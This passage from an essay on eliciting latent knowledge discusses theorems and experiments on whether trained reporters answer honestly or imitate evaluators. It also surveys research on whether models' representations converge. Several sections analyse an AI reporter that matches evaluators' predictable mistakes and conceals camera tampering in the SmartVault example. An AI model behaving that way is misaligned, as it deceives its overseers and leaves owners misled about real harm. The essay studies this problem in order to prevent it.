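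Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into theorems. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score that training rewards. The agent observes some of the variables, receives a question about another variable $Y$, and gives an answer. It has its own model of the world, $M^A$, which may differ from the true one. An answer $y$ is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model:

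$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y\mid\text{observations})\;\ge\;\Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid\text{observations})\quad\text{for every }\hat y.$$

An answer is truthful if it is correct, so an honest answer is not always truthful. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong decision. But if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

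The definition covers only the agent's best guess. A reporter that answers "the diamond is safe" counts as honest whether it gives theft a probability of 40% or one in a million, though the difference matters to the vault's owner. Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses partly because language models usually make plain assertions, and they accept that questions about probabilities would need an adapted definition.

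### Mistakes that a model can predict

In their setting, the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a "learnable" mistake if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent (one that always gets the best achievable score) is an "evaluation simulator", their more general name for the human simulator. This is because the best-scoring answer is always the evaluator's most likely verdict, which in these cases differs from what the agent believes.

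An evaluator's mistakes can make a false answer score better than a true one if they follow a pattern the AI can learn. Suppose the evaluator misjudges nine thefts in ten when the vault's floor is wet. Answering "safe" then scores better whenever the floor is wet. If the evaluator instead misjudges one theft in ten for no discernible reason, "stolen" still matches its verdict on nine thefts out of ten.

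The size of the gain doesn't matter in the theorem, because an optimal agent takes any gain. It does matter once trainers also penalise length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator is 2,000 bits shorter than the human simulator and gives the true answer a probability of 99.9%. Under the usual logarithmic score, it loses $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, on each wrong label. The human simulator predicts the wrong labels and loses almost nothing on them. With 1,000 predictable errors in the labels, the translator loses about 10,000 bits, so even after saving 2,000 on length it is 8,000 behind. The two reporters tie at about 200 errors, or one in 5,000 if there are a million labels.

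Cost therefore still matters here, because it determines how many errors training can tolerate. With a translator that was 4,000 bits shorter, training could tolerate 400 errors. Trainers could also count each bit of length six times, which would turn the 2,000-bit advantage into 12,000. But training would then discard any part of a reporter that saves less than six bits of error for each bit of its length, and some of those parts might be translating accurately.

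The proof also covers only the circumstances in which the agent is optimal. If those are only the training scenes, a translator with the added rule "say 'safe' if the floor is wet" matches the same labels. If the rule takes 300 bits, this patched translator is still 1,700 bits shorter than the human simulator. It would give wrong answers about wet floors but answer honestly about everything else. But each new kind of mistake needs another rule, and once the rules take more than 2,000 bits, the human simulator is shorter. A thousand mistakes are therefore much less harmful if they are all of one kind than if they are of a hundred kinds.

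Yudkowsky had earlier described the same difficulty as the problem of "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The AI is supposed to learn from the button what a strawberry is. But the person at the button might slip on a banana peel and label a scarf as a strawberry, and explaining that label requires facts about the person and the floor rather than about strawberries. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the best predictor of the labels will always include a model of the person at the button. A weaker AI may be unable to predict the person's mistakes, so they act as noise. The same labels can therefore be good enough for a weaker AI but favour imitation in a more capable one.

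Christiano and colleagues think that label errors are easier to handle than a training method that prefers the human simulator even when the labels are perfect. A method that favoured honesty with perfect labels would also tolerate a few errors. They suggest several ways to keep errors rare enough. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that arbitrary human preferences no longer count against the honest reporter. An AI critic could point out how a judgment might be mistaken, and the labeller could then decline to give one. Trainers could also find the few labels that most affect a reporter's answers in cases where the honest reporter and the human simulator disagree, and recheck or discard them.

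With such help, they don't consider one confident mistake in a billion an extraordinary standard. That seems optimistic, because labellers with the same training and instructions have the same blind spots, and each blind spot produces many predictable mistakes at once. The critic is the most promising remedy because its warning can reveal a blind spot, but it can't help if people would reject the warning.

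### Perfect labels

The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label code as working or broken, but the trained model later has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. As in the SmartVault, honesty and imitation lead to the same answers throughout training, so a method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

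The theorem follows almost directly from the meaning of "indifferent", so its condition is the interesting part. Any method that guarantees honesty has to prefer some agents to others that score equally well. A penalty on length or running time creates such a preference. The theorem therefore leaves open whether preferring short or fast reporters could select the honest one, and it gives trainers a reason to look for a preference that does.

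Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and the map $c$ from the AI's model to the human's is the identity. So even when nothing needs translating, perfect feedback doesn't guarantee an honest answer.

A penalty on length may fail even in this case. The evaluator is a node in the diagram, so an agent that has modelled the whole diagram can report either the truth or the evaluator's verdict by copying the relevant node, and the two instructions are about equally long. This is an extreme case of a reporter borrowing the predictor's model of people. Something other than length would have to separate the two, such as a penalty on variables computed late, since the verdict usually depends on what happened in the scene.

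### Translators without limits

A different objection is that translation can be too easy. In logic, an interpretation of a set of sentences assigns their names and predicates to a collection of objects, and is a model of the sentences if it makes them all true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model, and the proof shows how to construct one. The objects in a model can be anything, including numbers.

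Suppose the predictor's internal states are the objects and the trainers' labels are the sentences. A reporter gets a perfect score if it interprets the states so that the labels come out true. It could match the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if that happened to fit the labels better. It could also work out what a person would say and then construct an interpretation that makes the statement true. Such a reporter is formally a translator, because each answer follows from a mapping between words and internal states, but it gives the same answers as the human simulator. It is easy to make answers true under some interpretation, but the owner needs them to be true under the intended one.

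Requiring the mapping to respect causes doesn't solve the problem unless one also restricts the mapping, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under this requirement, if a pattern of activity in the predictor means "diamond present", then altering the pattern should change what the predictor does next in the way that removing a diamond would. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use a test of this kind called causal abstraction.

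One of their tasks is to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The right answer is Juana. The researchers hypothesize that a language model does this using a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. To test this, they run the model on two sentences and use an "alignment map" to convert the activations in one layer into new coordinates. They copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from one run to the other, convert the result back into activations and let the model finish. The test succeeds if the model now gives the name the hypothesis predicts.

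They prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, notably that each layer keeps all the information about the input and could still lead to any output.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because the method also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers tested small Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The largest began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer neural network as the alignment map, the hypothesis could be aligned with it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, when its weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the hypothesis could be aligned with them too, though less well after training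 than before it. On a simpler task, deciding whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both, the method reached more than 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights.

A random network scrambles its input but can still preserve the information in it. A powerful map can unscramble the sentence, work out who is giving the mango, and set the activations so that the remaining layers produce the right name. The high score then reflects work done by the map. A large enough reporter could do the same with the SmartVault's predictor, by reconstructing the footage from the internal state and computing the answers itself.

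*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an old puzzle in philosophy. On a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Philosophers had assumed that stricter requirements about causes, and about what would have happened otherwise, would rule this out. The paper explains that these requirements don't rule it out if the translation is unconstrained, because every network then implements every algorithm under minimal conditions.

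The reply is to limit how complex the map can be, and the same experiments partly support this. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler maps became good enough. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect scores, while a linear map came close only when the model was fully trained. So success with a simple map is informative about the model, even though success with an eight-layer map is not. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one of the algorithms they tried on the vector task, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because even the most powerful map was too small.

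Limiting the length of a translation makes its success evidence about the predictor, as a counting argument shows. Suppose there are 1,000 scenes, each labeled yes or no for whether a diamond is present, and the predictor is in a different state in each. A table with one bit per scene can match any set of labels, so its success is no evidence that the predictor represents diamonds. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of labels but fewer than $2^{51}$ reporters of 50 bits or less. If the labels were random, the chance that any of these reporters would match all of them would be below $2^{-949}$. If a reporter this short does match them all, the labels are almost certainly related to the predictor's state.

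Longer translations therefore need more evidence. The 13,700-bit dictionary in the Game of Life example could easily fit 1,000 arbitrary labels, so trainers would need well over 13,700 labels before a good fit was meaningful evidence. If 99% of the labels were "safe", each would carry only about 0.08 bits of information, and trainers would need more than 170,000. As the mismatch grows, the honest reporter becomes harder to select and harder to tell apart from an invention.

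A limit on length is still not enough, because the human simulator also has a real relation to the labels, and it may be short. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps, which are very simple, can link causally unrelated features of a network so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increase the risk. For example, one can find a false pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. But a tight limit may exclude the correct map, because the network may hold the real variable in a form that only a more complex map can read.

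Researchers can also assign each variable its own separate part of the network, test for influences that the map leaves out, and alter several variables at once. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends these steps and concludes that they reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it. The complexity of a map clearly needs some limit, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set one, and an earlier debate about probes (small models trained to read facts off a network's activations) never settled the same question.

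### More than one correct translation

There may also be no single correct translation for a reporter to find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the valid maps between a network and a given higher-level description of it aren't unique. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a much more general argument in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who visits people whose language is unknown and hears one of them call out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, so pointing can't distinguish them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as", and adjusting that translation can make the answers fit any of the three meanings.

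Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them the right one. If so, translation has no definite cost, because the cost depends on which manual one tries to write.

Much of this indeterminacy is harmless in the diamond example. "There is a diamond in the room" is true in the same circumstances as "there are undetached diamond parts in the room". The vault owner only needs the right yes or no, so the reporter can use either manual, and trainers can choose the shortest. The human simulator is different because its answer changes when someone rigs the camera. Quine also made a stronger claim, that two acceptable manuals could disagree about whether a whole sentence is true, which would matter to the owner. He thought this least likely for sentences that people can check by looking.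 A sentence about a diamond behind a fake screen is not quite of that kind, although anyone who walked round the screen could check it. The theorem on natural latents offers an answer to Quine for concepts that meet its conditions.

Physics gives a related reason to doubt that the world itself supplies our concepts. Thermodynamics is the standard example of a high-level theory that follows from a lower-level one, but the derivation depends on choices. Entropy, roughly, measures how many microscopic arrangements an observer treats as the same, so two observers can both do the physics correctly and get different answers. If we remove the wall between one mole each of two gases at the same temperature and pressure, entropy rises by $2R\ln 2$ (about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where $R$ is the gas constant) for an observer who distinguishes the gases, but doesn't rise for one who treats them as the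 same gas.

The derivation also needs an assumption about how the universe began, which isn't part of the laws of particle motion. Theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly either. For example, a perfectly sharp boiling point exists in the mathematics only for infinitely many particles. On this view, physics is a patchwork of descriptions, each suited to a particular scale and particular instruments, and an AI with different instruments might reasonably divide the world differently.

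This weakens the claim that every capable mind must arrive at our concepts, but it is a weaker argument against translation. The entropy has a definite value once someone specifies which differences to ignore. A predictor that tracks the two gases separately can still compute that value for a person who doesn't distinguish them. The translator only needs a description of what that person ignores, which adds a finite amount to its length. If the predictor lumps together things that people distinguish, no translator can recover the difference from the predictor's state, because the state doesn't contain it.

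Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by keeping to unambiguous questions, though an unfamiliar ontology doesn't by itself make a question ambiguous. Suppose that an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no lasting object that corresponds to the chair, but if nobody has touched the chair since, the answer should still be yes. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece, even though people can argue about whether the result is the same chair.

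The important questions are often about why things look as they do. Suppose an AI makes a strawberry atom by atom. Whether the result counts as a strawberry is debatable, but it clearly didn't grow on a plant. If the AI made the plant instead, we can ask where the plant came from, and keep going back until we reach something that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Even questions about miasma, which doesn't exist, can be partly answered this way. If ten guests catch flu at a party, a reporter may tell people who believe in miasma that it was present, because something real causes the pattern they use the word for. The reporter shouldn't say this if someone poisoned the guests one by one.

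This is a good reply for the SmartVault, but it makes the reporter's task harder, because the reporter now has to translate explanations as well as states. It needs human concepts for the causes of what people see, and each added concept makes the reporter longer. A planner that searches for good-looking outcomes may also produce borderline cases far more often than ordinary life does, so people would have to ask about origins more often.

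The restriction leaves out some harms. Suppose tiny machines in a man's brain affect which number he picks when asked for a random one. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, since people have no better account of such choices. If the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not answer that he learned it at school. But the reporter would not have to reveal that an advertisement had slowly changed a person's values in a way nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation separately, by asking what the person would have come to value after seeing any of the many other advertisements that had seemed just as acceptable beforehand. If almost all of those versions of the person would reject the values the person actually reached, that is a reason to distrust those values, even if nobody can explain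 how the advertisement worked.

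## Do models' representations converge as they improve?

If models represent the world more similarly as they improve, a translator that works for one should work for others with small changes, and researchers could develop it on today's models. Every new predictor will need a new translator if each model has its own concepts. Convergence is also a part of the natural abstraction hypothesis that researchers can test by measurement.

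*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes four easily confused claims: that models share some structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it reflects the fundamental structure of reality. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first two.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and captions are like shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the world behind them. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, and that a bigger model is more likely to be able to express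 the best one. They also note that models with different senses may never match completely, because touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

Their main measure is neighbour overlap. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which one can treat as a point in space. For each of $n$ inputs $i$, one finds the $k$ nearest other inputs in model A, written $N_k^A(i)$, does the same in model B, and averages the fraction that the two sets have in common:

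$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

To compare a vision model with a language model, one gives the first a set of pictures and the second their captions.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs, not only the close ones. For each model, it subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, then builds a table of how similar each pair of inputs is. CKA measures how well the two models' tables match, from 0 to 1. If each embedding is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

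Here is an invented example with three such models.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Model C | 0 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 20 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so their neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1. But the vehicles and the fruit have swapped places, and CKA is only 0.25. Models A and C have the same overall order, which gives a CKA of 0.88, but in model C the dog is closer to the car than to the cat. Only two of the six nearest neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.33. The two measures therefore disagree about whether B or C is more like A.

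Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had neighbours more similar to one another's than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, most of them trained on only images or only text. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours for captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the pictures, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

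### The dispute over the trend

Two unrelated models can get a CKA score well above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance score grows with the ratio of the embedding's length to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Neighbour overlap has much less of this problem. With 1,024 inputs and $k=10$, its chance value is $10/1{,}023$, about 1%, however wide the models are. Depth also inflates both scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores.

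Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, recompute the best match, and repeat this many times. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, $\tau$, becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances or the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

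Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. Chance scores differ between layers, and the threshold for the best match depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. In an invented example, the best match rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.375 to 0.333.

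They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Best match, raw | Best match, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. This is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, as they do, but not as established. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, and three models fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six.

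In another of their results, whether larger BLOOMZ models looked more or less like vision models depended on a routine step in data preparation, which is a problem for both sides. In the middle layers, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when they prepared the embeddings as Huh and colleagues had, which includes clipping extreme values. When they only rescaled each embedding to the same length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

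*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the Aristotelian argument. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them, so either difference could explain why their results differ. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. Across the same kind of vision and language pairs, this overlap survived calibration in all 204 cases and generally rose with model size.

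They then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. With the penalty set so that a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. With a stricter penalty, where a 1% difference has about the same effect, both scores kept about 6%, and their rise with model size weakened. This suggests that, at both scales, models' representations are similar in which inputs they group together but much less similar in the distances between those inputs.

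The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the example above, the trees for models A and B share three of their five links (cat–dog, car–lorry and apple–pear), and neighbour overlap had already counted all three. Shi and colleagues found that this was true of about 88% of the shared links in pairs of real models. In most pairs, there were more of the remaining shared links than chance would produce, but the researchers couldn't establish that their number increases with model size.

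The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to a million pairs of pictures and captions instead of 1,024, and the overlap fell sharply when $k$ stayed fixed. In Shi and colleagues' version, with ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. A larger collection makes the test harder because the ten nearest pictures are much closer to the original. When Shi and colleagues increased $k$ in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap hardly changed. A caption and its picture are therefore in roughly the same broad region in the two models, but their closest neighbours are almost all different.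 Copies of one small language model trained from different random starts were much more alike, and their overlap barely fell.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the original trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. The similarity between vision and language models can even exceed the similarity within models trained to match pictures to text, but it remains far below that between two models of the same kind. The growth in shared neighbours is reasonably well supported, though it depends on how the data is prepared. It is still unsettled whether the overall layout converges.

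### What language models share before they answer

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they also measured untrained copies with random weights. The average CKA between networks was 0.864 for the untrained ones and 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

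Width can't be the whole explanation, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and its chance value here is under 1%. A more likely reason is that two untrained networks given the same text both preserve the similarities in it. The choice of layers also matters, since the trained models reached a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers, higher than the untrained average. The result doesn't contradict Huh and colleagues' trend, which concerns differences between trained models. Models could become less alike early in training and then more alike as they improve.

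The more important finding for a reporter is that the models are most alike in their earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. So the models encode a question in similar ways and then process it differently. They were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

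They also tested something close to a shared reporter by training a probe on one model to detect whether its answer was right, then applying the probe to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time. In this test, the probe was almost useless on the other model, despite the models' high similarity scores.

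### Models that predict the effects of actions

Most of this research uses models of still pictures and text, whereas the SmartVault's predictor forecasts what will happen after a sequence of actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied small models of this type in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and handling a rope. Each model combined a different fixed vision network with a six-layer predictor, which learned to forecast the network's next output from past outputs and actions.

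Early in training, the predictors usually had less neighbour overlap with a chosen reference model than their vision networks had with its vision network. By the tenth pass through the data, overlap had often risen again, especially for predictors whose vision networks were transformers, the architecture behind most current models. Learning to forecast the same world seems to have made the predictors more alike, since their representations hadn't simply reverted to those of their vision networks. With further training, the overlap sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

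The representations of the predictor with a ResNet, an older type of vision network, never became similar to those of the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but that predictor also performed worst on four of the five tasks, so the difference could equally be due to its being a weaker model.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small two-layer adapters to convert between them. In one maze task, the combined models reached the goal in 72–90% of trials. In a second task with a wall, success ranged from 0% to 64%. Joining the first half of a predictor built on the vision network DINOv2 to the second half of one built on MAE gave 42% success, while the reverse order gave 2%. They attribute this to the MAE model being a weaker planner in that task, and to the adapter being unable to supply information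 that the first half doesn't contain. A short translation between predictors therefore exists in some cases, but it can be missing even between two models of the same small world.

### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates between the embeddings that different models make from passages of text for search. They trained it without matched examples, using a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts. The translator is trained to meet three conditions at once: its output must be hard for another network to distinguish from the second model's real embeddings, translating there and back must return the original, and embeddings that were similar to each other must stay similar.

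To test it, they translated a text's embedding from one model and looked for the second model's embedding of the same text among 8,192 candidates. When the two models had different base networks, the nearest candidate was correct in 82–100% of cases, compared with about 0% without translation. Some models built on the same base network needed hardly any translation.

This is the clearest evidence that separately trained models can share enough structure to be easy to translate between. However, translation between models with different base networks was only 1–60% accurate on medical records, which are unlike the questions and encyclopedia text used in training. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, succeeded in 0–72% of cases.

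A translation between two models' embeddings can score high on similarity and still be inaccurate. When the translator from GTR to E5 was tested on medical records instead of ordinary text, the average similarity between its output and the correct embedding only fell from 0.83 to 0.82, but its accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. This is probably because medical records all resemble each other, so a translated embedding can be close to the correct one but even closer to hundreds of wrong ones.

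*mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the multilayer perceptrons of the vec2vec translator with linear transformations. A linear map between two embeddings of 768 numbers, the usual length in these experiments, has $768^2=589{,}824$ parameters, about 0.5% as many as an embedding model with 110 million. Applying the map takes about one multiplication per parameter. Finding a translator is harder than applying one. Given a million embeddings from one model, vec2vec's accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from the other, 81% with 50,000, and 92% with a million. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

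The method needs no labels, which makes it attractive for eliciting knowledge that people can't check. However, it works by making the translations as a whole resemble the target model's usual outputs, which would be a mistake for the SmartVault. In the earlier example with the feature X, the predictor gives tampering a much higher probability than people do, so training a translator to reproduce the human pattern would push it to describe most of the tampering as something else.

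### What a similarity score implies about cost

A CKA of exactly 1 guarantees a simple translation. The two sets of embeddings are then the same apart from a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, so a linear map converts one into the other. Scores below 1 guarantee much less, and a low score doesn't mean that translation is complicated. Suppose two models have the same 100 independent coordinates with equal spread, except that one model multiplies the first coordinate by 100. CKA is then about 0.10, even though translating that model's embeddings into the other's only requires dividing the first coordinate by 100.

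*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that any claim about representations must specify which changes count as mere redescription. CKA ignores rotations but penalises stretching. Both are easy for a translator to undo, so CKA can indicate a large difference between representations that are easy to translate.

Neighbour overlap can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose two models each sort 1,024 pictures into the same 512 close pairs, but arrange the pairs in unrelated orders. With $k=1$, the overlap is 1, the maximum. If no rule connects the two orders, a translator needs a list matching each pair's position in one model to its position in the other, as with the scrambled temperature scale. The list takes about 3,900 bits here and gets longer with more pairs, while the overlap stays at 1.

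Real models are probably not this badly scrambled. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models record roughly the same attributes of each thing, such as "animal" or "red", and represent each attribute as a direction in space. The directions and the weight given to each attribute differ between models. Things that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good model, though the overall layout could vary. To support this, they extracted attributes from many models and found that these often matched better across models than the original embeddings did.

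If they are right, translation requires fairly little information, because a translator needs only one direction for each attribute, which is 768 numbers for an embedding of length 768. But they also found that the representations in language models and text-embedding models match more closely for common words than for rare ones. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about ten times the error. Training data would rarely include an unusual method of tampering with a camera, so models' representations of it may have the least in common.

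Even complete convergence would mainly reduce the number of translators people need, not their length. If ten predictors share a concept that no person has, a translator built for one may work for the other nine after a small conversion, but the part that expresses the concept in human terms would be no shorter. The models in these studies also learned largely from text and pictures that people made, so some of what they share may come from that material.

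Similarity between models' representations also doesn't settle what those representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a pattern of activity occurs when an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the pattern means "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". Similarly, two predictors might have perfectly matching patterns that occur whenever the vault's diamond is on camera. Unless the comparison includes scenes with a rigged camera, the patterns will match equally well whether they represent the diamond or only footage of what looks like one.

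## Do models keep to human concepts beyond human ability?

Models could become more alike as they improve while becoming less like people. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) relayed Olah's conjecture about when this might happen. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks.

According to Olah, very simple models are easy to understand, because anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat larger models are harder to understand, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. More capable models have clearer concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to understand than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which models would use concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

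Hubinger offers no measurements for that last part, and warns that the account is an interpretation of Olah's views. Hubinger also suspects that the final fall appears only because humans are examining the models unaided. With AI assistance, models might keep getting easier to understand, or at least get no harder.

Two simpler curves are possible. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, capable models should stay easy to understand, because they need the same concepts as people. If Yudkowsky is right, models become steadily more alien as they become more powerful. Olah's curve looks the same as a steady rise up to human level, so researchers can only tell the two apart by studying models that have passed it. Models have been better than humans in narrow fields such as chess for years.

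Even if the curve falls, translation needn't get longer. Suppose a predictor has 100 human concepts, and a larger one adds 900 that nobody recognises. The share that people recognise drops from 100% to 10%, but a reporter that only has to find the diamond can be as short as before. Translation gets longer if the new concepts replace the old ones, so that "diamond" has to be expressed as a complicated combination of concepts people have no words for.

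### Vision models that pass human accuracy

The best evidence for a peak comes from image classifiers. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares them with primates in three ways.

The first comparison uses Brain-Score, a public benchmark with recordings from a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. Researchers fit a linear map from a model's units to the neurons' responses, then test how well it predicts responses to new images. For years, models that classified images better also predicted the neurons' responses better, until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, and explained about half the variation in the responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models predicted the responses less well.

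Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of models on a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of an image. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet and four exceeded it. The fit to the neurons again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better than human accuracy, fit the neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a much weaker model from 2019.

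The third comparison used an online game in which people highlighted the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. The researchers compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each model's decision. The closest-matching model captured about half the variation in what people highlighted. Models that recognised objects more accurately matched people much less well, partly because they relied on things like backgrounds and watermarks.

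This closely resembles Olah's curve, but nothing links the peak to human ability. The turning point falls at a different model in each comparison, and the trend lines follow only the best-matching models at each level of accuracy. Likeness also depends on the measure. An earlier paper from the same group, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), notes that larger and more accurate models capture many aspects of primate behaviour better but get worse at predicting how similar people find two images.

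The linear map in the first two comparisons is a kind of translator with a fixed form. Its accuracy falls, as we would expect if translation were becoming more complex. But it translates into the activity of monkey neurons, which is very different from answering a person's question. A classifier that uses a watermark to recognise a dog may still represent the dog in a way that is easy to read.

The decline isn't inevitable either. When Linsley and colleagues also trained models to rely on the parts of each picture that people had highlighted, the models' decisions became more human-like and their fit to the neurons improved. This method requires people who can already identify the right features.

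### Language models that read too well

People slow down at words they don't expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

$$S(w_t)=-\log_2 P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

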